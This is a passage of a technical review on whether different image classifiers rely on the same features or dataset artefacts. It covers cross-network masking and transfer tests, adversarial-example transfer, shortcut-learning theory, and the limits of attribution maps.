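The subsets worked much less well on other networks. A VGG16 classified one ResNet18's subsets correctly 27.5% of the time, and a ResNet20 did so 29.2% of the time. Random subsets of the same size gave about 10% accuracy, which is chance. The ResNet18's subsets therefore improved on random ones by only about a fifth as much as each network's own subsets did.

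A second ResNet18 did no better than the VGG, at 25.8%, so the difference between architectures was no larger than the difference between two training runs. The result therefore does not show that a VGG and a ResNet use different features.

Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that a network might learn to rely on. That may be right, but a single network also has many sufficient subsets of pixels. A faster version of their search selected pixels mostly near the edges of the image, unlike the original version, yet both found sufficient subsets. The 2025 search for frequency shortcuts had a similar problem. So if B fails on A's subset, B may still use some of the same features when it sees the whole image.

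On ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for an Inception v3 to classify an image often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky, all of which are plausible dataset artefacts. The team gave one network's sufficient pixels to another only on CIFAR-10. Giving the ImageNet pixels to an ordinary ResNet50 would have been a good way to test whether it too could recognise a panda partly by the bamboo.

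### Training a new network on another network's pixels

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks from scratch on the 5% subsets and tested them on subsets of new images. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent. The last row gives each architecture's accuracy with complete images.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
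|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| None (complete images) | – | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |

They conclude that the subsets contain valid signals that any of the architectures can use. But accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels, not which network learned from them. A ResNet20 scores 92.5% with complete images and 94.9% with the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected. Those pixels can't contain more information about the object than the complete image, so the extra information probably came from the ResNet18's choice of pixels.

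The search keeps the pixels that support the selecting network's answer, in both the training and test images. The pattern of remaining pixels can therefore encode that answer, and a new network can learn to predict the answer from the pattern. To that extent, the new networks were copying the ResNet18's predictions rather than relying on the same features of the photograph.

The results on ImageNet have the same weakness. A DenseNet-121 trained on the 10% of pixels that a ResNet50 selected reached 65.7% accuracy, the same as a new ResNet50 trained on those pixels. But a ResNet50 trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 55.7%, so most of this accuracy did not require the first ResNet50's selection. The other ten points could come from more informative pixels or from answers leaked by the ResNet50 that selected them.

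### Cross-testing on larger regions

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran transfer tests on 19 ImageNet networks, using regions instead of scattered pixels. They made the maps with iGOS++, a method that searches for a small, smooth mask that strongly affects the network's output, on a 28×28 grid. They then blurred the image completely, gradually revealed it in the order given by network A's map, and recorded network B's confidence in the class at each step. The insertion score s is B's average confidence over this process. Because some networks are more confident than others, they rescaled it to

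(s − b) / (t − b),

where t is B's average confidence on complete images and b is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. A score of 1 means that B was as confident on average during the process as it is on complete images.

The table shows four of the networks. Swin-T is a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image.

| Network tested | VGG19's map | ResNet50's map | ConvNeXt-T's map | Swin-T's map |
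|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

VGG19 and ResNet50 each did nearly as well with the other's map as with their own. The closest thing to a retraining baseline is a ResNet50 with a newer training procedure, whose retrained copies scored 0.885 with one another's maps. VGG19 and ResNet50 scored about as high with each other's maps (0.86 and 0.88). Deletion gave a similar result. Removing regions in the order given by VGG19's map lowered ResNet50's score to 0.175, compared with 0.125 for ResNet50's own map. The retrained copies' score fell to 0.185 with one another's maps.

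Training procedure seems to matter at least as much as architecture here. The study included other ResNet50s trained with heavier data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The standard ResNet50 scored 0.82 with maps from two of them, which is lower than its score with maps from VGG19.

Jiang and colleagues found that the networks fell into five groups: older CNNs (VGG19 and ResNet50), newer CNNs, ConvNeXts, ordinary transformers and *distilled* transformers, which learn partly by imitating a CNN's outputs. Distillation brought transformers closer to the CNNs. For example, ResNet50 scored 0.76 with the map of a transformer called DeiT-S and 0.84 with the map of the distilled DeiT-S. The study included no DenseNet.

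The scores are also asymmetric. Maps from the older CNNs worked fairly well on every network, while VGG19 and ResNet50 did badly with ConvNeXt's maps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the older networks use fewer features, most of which the newer ones also use. Alternatively, the older networks may handle incomplete images less well. The paper cites an earlier finding that when half of each image's regions were removed at random, DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy on ImageNet while ResNet50 dropped to 0.1%.

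A second experiment in the paper helps explain why a single map can miss shared features. The team divided each image into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept a network's confidence at 90% or more of its original level. For both VGG19 and ResNet50, they found about seven such sets per image, each containing about seven patches. A network can therefore recognise an object from any of several combinations of parts, and one map may show only one of them.

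They also removed further patches from these sets and counted how many of the reduced sets kept at least half the original confidence. The count was about 300 per image for VGG19 and ResNet50 but more than 5,000 for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. To their surprise, the main cause of this difference was the normalisation method, which determines how signals are rescaled inside the network. Changing it in a version of ConvNeXt, without replacing the convolutions, reduced the count from 3,090 to 673. VGG19 and ResNet50 are therefore similar in how they combine parts as well as in which regions they can use.

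### Why the two studies differ

In one study, a ResNet18's pixels were of little use to a VGG16. In the other, a VGG19 did almost as well with a ResNet50's regions as with its own. Part of the difference is due to size, because fifty scattered pixels can suit the peculiarities of one trained network, whereas a smooth region usually shows a recognisable part of the object.

The measures differ too. Carter and colleagues tested the networks with 5% of each image, whereas the insertion score averages over the whole process of revealing the image, and most networks will recognise a bird once they can see most of it. The published tables also include no random mask, so we can't tell how much of a score such as 0.86 any mask would achieve. A mask that revealed the centre of every photograph first might do well.

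These scores therefore suggest that ImageNet-trained VGGs and ResNets can use many of the same image regions. They don't show that those regions contain an artefact, since a shared region could be a bird's head or the branch it sits on.

### Learning from changes that misled another network

A transfer test can also change the image slightly instead of masking it. An *adversarial example* is an image with a change that people can barely see but that makes a network give the wrong answer. Some changes made to fool one network also fool others. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that this happens because different networks learn the same *non-robust features*.

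For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as a number calculated from the image x. The feature is *useful* if

the average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robust* if this remains true after the worst small change δ that the experimenter allows:

the average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

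A non-robust feature is one that helps to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network would assign it to the next class in the list, and changed the label to match. A photograph of a dog still looked like a dog to people but now had the label "frog". A new network trained on these images could learn to associate "frog" with either dog shapes or the faint pattern added to the photograph. Relying on dog shapes in this way would give the wrong answer on ordinary photographs.

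The new network classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Only 16.2% of its answers matched the shifted labels, which it would have given if it had learned the first rule. It had therefore learned mostly from the faint patterns, which must also occur in unaltered photographs. The protective noise in the planted-artefact experiments, by contrast, was designed to teach networks nothing useful about ordinary images.

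They then trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. The relationship also held when they counted only cases where the second network gave the specific wrong answer the example was designed to produce. A trend across five architectures can't rule out other explanations, however. The paper also gives each architecture's values only in charts.

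### Do shared changes mean shared artefacts?

Two networks can respond to the same small change because their *decision boundaries* are similar. A decision boundary separates the images that a network assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. If a VGG and a ResNet have similar boundaries between cats and dogs, a change that pushes a photograph across one boundary will often push it across the other. This similarity needn't involve any particular mark or background in the photographs.

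*RobustBlack* (2024) lists several explanations of transfer besides non-robust features, including changes that align with the weights of many networks and large regions of altered images that fool several networks at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another cause, as its title indicates. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the shared regions could result from shared features. They also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features. Those examples didn't transfer, and networks couldn't learn a good classifier from them, which fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer when they exploit useful features.

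Even if two networks share non-robust features, those features may not be dataset artefacts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, points out that such features help predict labels in natural images and so are not accidents of one training set. The network trained on relabelled dogs and frogs also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. But the new set came from the same repository of small web images as CIFAR-10, so the features might still fail on photographs from elsewhere.

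Recent results suggest that ordinary networks share less than the 2019 experiment might imply. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured whether classifiers are sensitive to small changes in the same parts of an image. Pairs of ordinary classifiers had close to zero similarity, and transfer between them was weak. Similarity was consistently positive only between adversarially trained networks, even when their architectures differed, and transfer between these networks was stronger. These results are compatible with the 2019 experiment, because Ilyas and colleagues showed which architectures were more vulnerable to a ResNet-50's adversarial examples and did not show that every pair of networks has much in common.

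How well adversarial examples transfer also depends on architecture. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they transfer strongly within a family of architectures but weakly between families, such as from CNNs to vision transformers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that the usual level of transfer varies with the pair of architectures, but in all the pairings of CNNs and transformers it tested, adversarial examples transferred better when they were made with adversarially trained networks. The evidence is mixed when the second network has ordinary training, because *RobustBlack* found that adversarially trained sources were a disadvantage against such networks.

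Shared features matter for security because they can make several systems fail together. An attacker who can't examine a system directly may learn about its weaknesses by studying a similar one. A hospital that runs a second network as a check on the first gains little protection if both respond to the same cue, even if one is a VGG and the other a DenseNet.

### Problems with masked images and some remedies

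As in the masking tests on X-rays, a network may fail on a masked image only because such images are unfamiliar to it. This effect can be large. In the random-pixel tests on ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet50 correctly classified only 0.3% of images that kept a random 10% of their pixels, compared with 55.7% for a ResNet50 trained on such images.

Filling the hidden part with a blur instead of a uniform colour makes the image less unnatural. When Jiang and colleagues set the hidden pixels to zero instead of blurring them, VGG19's score fell from 0.94 to 0.62 with its own map and from 0.86 to 0.53 with ResNet50's map. But across the six networks they tested this way, the ranking of the maps did not change for VGG19 or for ResNet50. The choice of filling may therefore affect how high the scores are more than it affects which networks seem alike.

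A more thorough remedy is to train new networks on masked images, but Carter and colleagues warn that these networks may not rely on the same features as networks trained on complete images. Their ResNet18s trained on 5% subsets classified only 21% of complete images correctly. A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the mask, as the ResNet20 probably did. A mask that follows an object's outline has the same problem, because the network can still identify a bird from the shape of the blacked-out area.

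A researcher can check for such a leak by training a network on the masks alone, with visible pixels in white and hidden ones in black. If the network predicts the class better than chance, the masks contain information about the class. Hiding the same box in every image avoids the problem, but this works only if the artefact is always in roughly the same place.

Another option is to train both networks from the start on images with randomly hidden parts. Masked test images then resemble the training data, and the random masks carry no information about the class. Carter and colleagues trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing and lost only one to three percentage points of accuracy. Preparing networks for a test that hides 90% of the image would require much heavier masking, which would probably reduce accuracy further.

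If the map suggests a particular artefact, the researcher may be able to edit that artefact instead of masking it. For example, she can use the VGG's map to find a suspicious marker on an X-ray, swap the marker as DeGrave and colleagues did, and give the edited image to both the VGG and the ResNet. Because the image still looks like an ordinary X-ray, a large change in both scores would be good evidence that both networks rely on the marker.

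## Theory: why networks converge on easy cues, and what matching maps leave open

If swapping a marker changes both a VGG's score and a ResNet's, both networks rely on the marker. The test doesn't show why the two designs learned to use it, or whether a third would too. Theorists have looked for an explanation in the training process, mostly by studying networks far simpler than a VGG.

### A bias towards simple cues

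Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. "Simple" often had no exact meaning, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined it for artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a cue's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. Suppose one cue is always −1 for class A and +1 for class B, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. A second cue is 0 for class A and either −1 or +1 for class B, so it needs two cuts. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but the first is simpler because it needs fewer cuts.

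They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with both cues, learns to use almost nothing but the simple one. Its weights on the simple cue become roughly √d times as large as its weights on the two-cut cue, where d is the number of inputs. This happens even if the two-cut cue separates the classes by a much wider gap. The proof assumes that the network is fully connected, that only its first layer is trained, and that every input other than the two cues is noise. It covers networks with different numbers of hidden units, so it gives some reason to expect networks of different widths to agree. It doesn't cover networks with convolutions, skip connections or more than one hidden layer.

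The same paper's experiments are more relevant to those differences. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. Every image in one class showed a 0 above a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 above a truck. They trained MobileNetV2 (a compact CNN), GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on these images. To test the networks, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which made that half useless for predicting the label. All four networks still ranked the images perfectly when the photographs were randomised, but randomising the digits lowered their ranking scores to between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave almost the same result.

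This is direct evidence that four quite different CNNs relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although GoogLeNet could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on them alone. But digits are easier to classify than vehicles, so the two cues weren't quite equally useful. Training also stopped once the error was very low, and a network that could already classify the digits had little error left to reduce by learning about vehicles. The comparison didn't include a VGG.

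Networks can rely on a simple cue even when it is less reliable than more complicated ones. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave fully connected networks a one-cut cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy, along with many cues that were more complicated but each allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes all reached about 95% and did not use the more complicated cues.

These results would explain agreement about metal tokens if tokens are simple in the same sense, but Shah and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis. It is hard to count the straight pieces needed to separate X-rays by their tokens. The explanation also risks being circular, because we might call a cue simple only because networks keep learning it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there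 was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous account, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that determine whether a network uses a cue. *Predictivity* is how often the cue indicates the correct label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. A cue is more available if it is stronger or repeated in more places, and less available if the network must undo a complicated transformation to recover it.

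To study the two separately, they generated data from two hidden features, a "core" feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut that was no more predictive. They multiplied each feature by an adjustable factor and added the results to make the input. They then compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, which would also make some use of the shortcut because the two features were correlated. Linear models stayed fairly close to this ideal, but networks with nonlinear units relied on the shortcut too much, sometimes preferring it to the more predictive feature. Deeper networks did so more than shallow ones.

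The accompanying theory covers very wide networks with two layers, using an approximation that treats training as a simpler kind of regression. For a network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the output is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is a feature's availability and μ increases with its predictivity. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28. According to this rule, the less predictive feature would need to be only about 1.24 times as available to have more influence. That figure shouldn't be applied to real networks, because the derivation also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together and replaces the ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation. For linear networks, the theory finds no such bias.

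Only the finding about depth predicts a difference between designs. It fits the planted-noise experiments, in which the shallow VGG-11 sometimes kept more accuracy than deeper networks. But Hermann and colleagues varied depth only in fully connected networks, so the match may be a coincidence. All their image experiments used a ResNet-18, which relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was more predictive. It also relied too much on the background when classifying birds. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made it rely more on the bird.

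In these artificial datasets, availability is a property of the input, so it is the same for every network. In practice, it must depend partly on the network's design. For example, a white square defined only by its position is more available to a fully connected network than to a CNN. The theory therefore predicts that two networks will share an artefact if both can extract it easily. A VGG and a DenseNet can probably both extract a metal disc easily, because each can detect it with a few filters.

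### A proof that training learns the shortcut first

The newest result, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), follows a network through training step by step. Each input consists of d numbers, each −1 or +1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the *exclusive or* (XOR) problem, in which neither number alone helps predict the label. A third number, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

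Early in training, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pair both grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets an initial push about √d times as large because x₃ correlates with the label on its own. The network soon classifies the typical examples correctly and with high confidence. Those examples then produce little error, so the XOR weights nearly stop growing. By the time a network without the shortcut would have learned XOR, this one is right on almost all the examples where the shortcut works and wrong on almost all those where it fails.

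The proof covers ordinary minibatch training of both layers, a wide range of network widths and nearly all random starting weights. It applies only to two-layer networks trained on fresh examples at every step, with inputs of −1 and +1, one shortcut and one real feature. Like the 2020 proof, it does not compare architectures.

It also requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so that examples contradicting the shortcut become ever rarer. Medical artefacts are seldom so reliable. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed no pneumonia, so a network that diagnosed it from the hospital alone would often be wrong. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a weaker shortcut with a fixed λ, the network eventually learned XOR but also kept the shortcut, with some neurons responding mainly to the shortcut and others mainly to the real feature. They call this evidence preliminary and have proved the result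 only for an idealised single neuron. If it carries over to medical images, two networks might both learn the token and the signs of disease but weight them differently.

### Room for networks to diverge

These theories apply best when one cue is clearly easier than the rest. If several cues are about equally easy and predictive, the data don't determine which one a network should use. This is where the Rashomon effect, a term Leo Breiman introduced to machine learning in 2001, becomes important. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, give a formal definition that they take from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. The *Rashomon set* of a reference model contains every model f in some class for which

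average error of f ≤ average error of the reference model + ε,

where ε is the difference in error that one is willing to ignore. A cue may be essential to one model in the set and irrelevant to another.

The Rashomon set describes which models are possible, but not how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on data in which the two cues, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the predictions on this data, so the Rashomon set includes models that use only the first cue, only the second, or any mixture. But gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays constant. If both weights start near zero, they finish almost equal, and retrained copies of the model will use the two cues in nearly the same way.

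Deep networks may behave differently. In the XOR proof, the weights on a cue grow roughly in proportion to their current size, so a small early lead can become large. If the same happens with two equally easy cues, a network could come to rely on either one by chance. This would help explain why retrained copies of the same network can have different attribution maps.

Spieker and colleagues looked for this kind of divergence in models that identify which road user caused a car's action. They kept 100 tree-based models and 32 neural networks whose performance was within 5% of the best of their kind, and found that feature rankings differed substantially between models of the same kind. They suggest that the ambiguity comes from the problem itself, not only from the models. Their models used descriptions of the spatial relations between objects instead of pixels, so the study is an example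 of the effect but doesn't measure it in CNNs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalises this kind of divergence, proving that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Roughly, if one model relies more on the token and an equally good one relies more on the printed text, a ranking faithful to each model must differ between them, while a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of them or leave the two cues unranked. We should therefore expect some disagreement between accurate maps of equally good models.

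### From matching maps to shared reasoning

Suppose the maps of a VGG and a ResNet agree on a bright corner, and someone concludes that the two networks reason alike. The argument has four steps:

1. The two networks' maps agree.
2. A network's map shows what the network relies on.
3. Networks that rely on the same region rely on the same feature in it.
4. Networks that rely on the same feature reason in the same way.

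A researcher can check the first step by measuring how similar the maps are and comparing the result with suitable controls. The other three steps can fail even if the maps are identical.

### Identical maps, different reliance

Suppose one hospital's X-rays all carry both a metal token and a printed hospital name, while another hospital's carry neither. One network gives a pneumonia score of 1 only if both marks are present, and another gives a score of 1 if at least one is present. The networks give the same score for every X-ray from either hospital, so no ordinary test set from these hospitals could show that they use different rules.

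SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average each mark's effect on the score over the orders in which the marks could be added. The input here is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0), so there are two orders. In the AND network, adding the token first changes nothing, because the name is still missing, and adding it second raises the score from 0 to 1. Its average effect is therefore 1/2. In the OR network, adding the token first raises the score from 0 to 1 and adding it second changes nothing, so the average is also 1/2. By symmetry, the name gets 1/2 in both networks too.

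| | AND network | OR network |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both marks | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the token | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of the name | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score with the token covered | 0 | 1 |
| Score with both marks covered | 0 | 0 |

The maps are identical, so any similarity measure would show perfect agreement. Yet covering the token reverses the AND network's answer and has no effect on the OR network's. On this X-ray, the AND network relies on the token, but the OR network doesn't because it needs only one of the two marks.

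Integrated Gradients has the same problem as SHAP. It also gives every mark 1/2 if we write the networks as the smooth functions x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The plain gradient does distinguish the networks, since it is 1 for each mark in the AND network and 0 in the OR network. Occlusion, which covers one mark at a time, distinguishes them too. But both methods give the OR network a blank map, although the two marks completely determine its answer. None of these methods can describe how the marks work together, because each gives only a single score per mark.

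### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is very general. Their theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of individual features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

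The question they ask is close to the one about artefacts: can a user tell from a feature's score whether small changes to that feature would affect the output? They measure success by *specificity*, the chance of recognising an insensitive model, and *sensitivity*, the chance of recognising a sensitive one, each taken for the worst-case model. For complete and linear methods, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

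A user who ignores the map and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the only feature is a token's brightness, which is 0.8, and the baseline is black, or 0. By completeness, the token's score is the model's output at 0.8 minus its output at 0. Model A outputs 0.3 at every brightness. Model B outputs 0.3 at black, falls to 0.1 at a brightness of 0.6, then rises in a straight line through 0.3 at 0.8 to 0.5 at full brightness. The token's score is 0 for both models, but making the token slightly brighter changes only model B's output. Now suppose model C matches model B from 0.6 upwards but outputs 0 at black. Models B and C respond identically to small changes near 0.8, but the token's score is 0 for B and 0.3 for C.

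Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution score and any behaviour near the image, some model has both, provided the class of models is rich enough and the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered. Large ReLU networks are rich enough. Two models can therefore have the same score for a region but behave in opposite ways near the image, or have different scores but behave the same way.

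The theorems don't apply to Grad-CAM, whose scores don't add up to a change in output, and for very small changes the plain gradient still answers the question correctly. Because they are worst-case results, the theorems show that misleading pairs of models exist, not that a VGG and a ResNet trained on the same X-rays are likely to be one. They also don't directly cover masking tests, which replace a token with the baseline itself. The AND/OR example does cover this case, and it shows that a complete method can fail there too.

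To see whether the problem affects trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten CNNs on each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the maps identified the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing on images, though the last three sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image result concerns slight changes to individual pixels, so a map could fail this test and still correctly indicate that covering a whole token would matter.

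*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features one by one fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem. In the AND/OR example, scoring the token and the name as one group would correctly show that both networks depend on the pair, but not which network needs both marks.

### Same region, same feature, same reasoning

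Even if both networks rely on the highlighted region, they may use different features in it. In the digit experiment, for example, all four CNNs relied on the part of the image that showed a 0 or a 1, but a network can distinguish these digits by the hole in the middle, the width of the shape or the number of white pixels. Shah and colleagues replaced the whole digit, so their test shows that the networks relied on the same part of the image, but not whether they used the same property of it.

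Covering a metal token also can't show whether a network relies on the disc or the letter on it. A researcher could test this by showing both networks a blank disc and a letter without a disc. If the VGG responds only to the disc and the ResNet only to the letter, they will behave differently at a hospital whose tokens carry no letters.

Two networks that rely on the same feature may also combine it with other evidence differently. One might add a fixed amount to the pneumonia score when it detects the disc, while another might use the disc to determine whether the lungs affect the score at all. Even networks with identical outputs could compute them by different steps, as different sorting algorithms do. This last difference is unimportant for predicting whether both networks will fail when the disc is missing, but it matters more for repairing them, because removing one filter might fix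 the first network and leave the second unchanged.

### Different maps, the same dependence

Two networks can also rely on the same artefact without their attribution maps overlapping. Suppose a hospital prints the same mark in the upper left and lower right corners of every X-ray. Network C has learned to use only the left mark, and network D only the right. Their maps share no bright area, so their overlap is zero. Yet both networks identify the hospital, and both will fail in the same way on X-rays from a hospital that prints no marks.

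Whether C and D rely on "the same feature" depends on how finely we divide the image into features. Covering the left mark affects only C, so at that level they differ. But removing every trace of the hospital affects both, so both depend on the source of the data. The second description is more useful for predicting how they will perform elsewhere. Low agreement between two networks' maps therefore does not guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

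### How much should agreement change our minds?

Agreement can still be evidence, even if it isn't proof. Its strength depends on how often maps would agree *without* shared reliance. Let p be the probability of shared reliance before anyone looks at the maps, a the probability that the maps agree if the networks share reliance, and b the probability that they agree if the networks don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of shared reliance after seeing agreement is

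pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

As an illustration, let p = 0.5 and a = 0.8. Agreement then raises the probability from 0.5 to only 0.57 if b = 0.6, but to 0.89 if b = 0.1. The maps are the same in both cases, and only the alternative explanations differ.

Centred objects and coarse maps both make b larger. If two networks' brightest cells each fell at random on a 7×7 grid, they would coincide about 2% of the time. Confining both to the nine central cells would raise this to about 11%. Shared pretraining can also raise b if both networks' maps highlight the same familiar edges and textures, whether or not these affect the diagnosis. It can also make both networks rely on the same mark, in which case the agreement correctly indicates shared reliance, but that reliance may not extend to CNNs trained from scratch.

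Adding more networks doesn't necessarily help. With b = 0.6, three independent cases of agreement would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.70. But if all the maps agree because the object is in the centre, the second and third cases add almost nothing, so the probability stays near 0.57. Fifty networks with the same pretraining and the same 7×7 grid may provide little more evidence than two.

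The theories of convergence mostly affect p. If an artefact is predictive and easy to extract, a researcher should expect, before seeing any maps, that a VGG and a ResNet will both rely on it. But many legitimate cues are also easy to extract, so she can't use simplicity bias to tell whether a shared bright spot is a dataset artefact or a sign of disease.

### Why compare maps at all?

The main argument for comparing maps is that it takes little work. A Grad-CAM map needs one forward and one backward pass through each network, with no retraining and no guess about what the artefact is. Testing everything directly would take far more computation. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input repeatedly and observing the output, and they prove that this works for models whose output can't change too abruptly. In their example, reliably checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes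 in just ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations. Covering one token takes only two, one before and one after, but the researcher must first suspect the token.

Attribution maps can help researchers choose which artefacts to test for. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues that current explanation methods offer no general guarantee of showing what a model uses, but she still describes their output as "supplementary and potentially useful". A region that several networks' maps highlight is a sensible place to start, because an artefact there might affect all of them.

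The researcher shouldn't discard regions that only one map highlights, however. With the duplicate marks, keeping only the regions shared by C and D would remove both marks from the list. She should also test regions in combination, because the OR network's answer doesn't change until both marks are gone. Covering every pair of cells in a 7×7 grid takes 1,176 tests per image for each network, but if the maps between them highlight five cells, she only has to test those five cells and their ten pairs.
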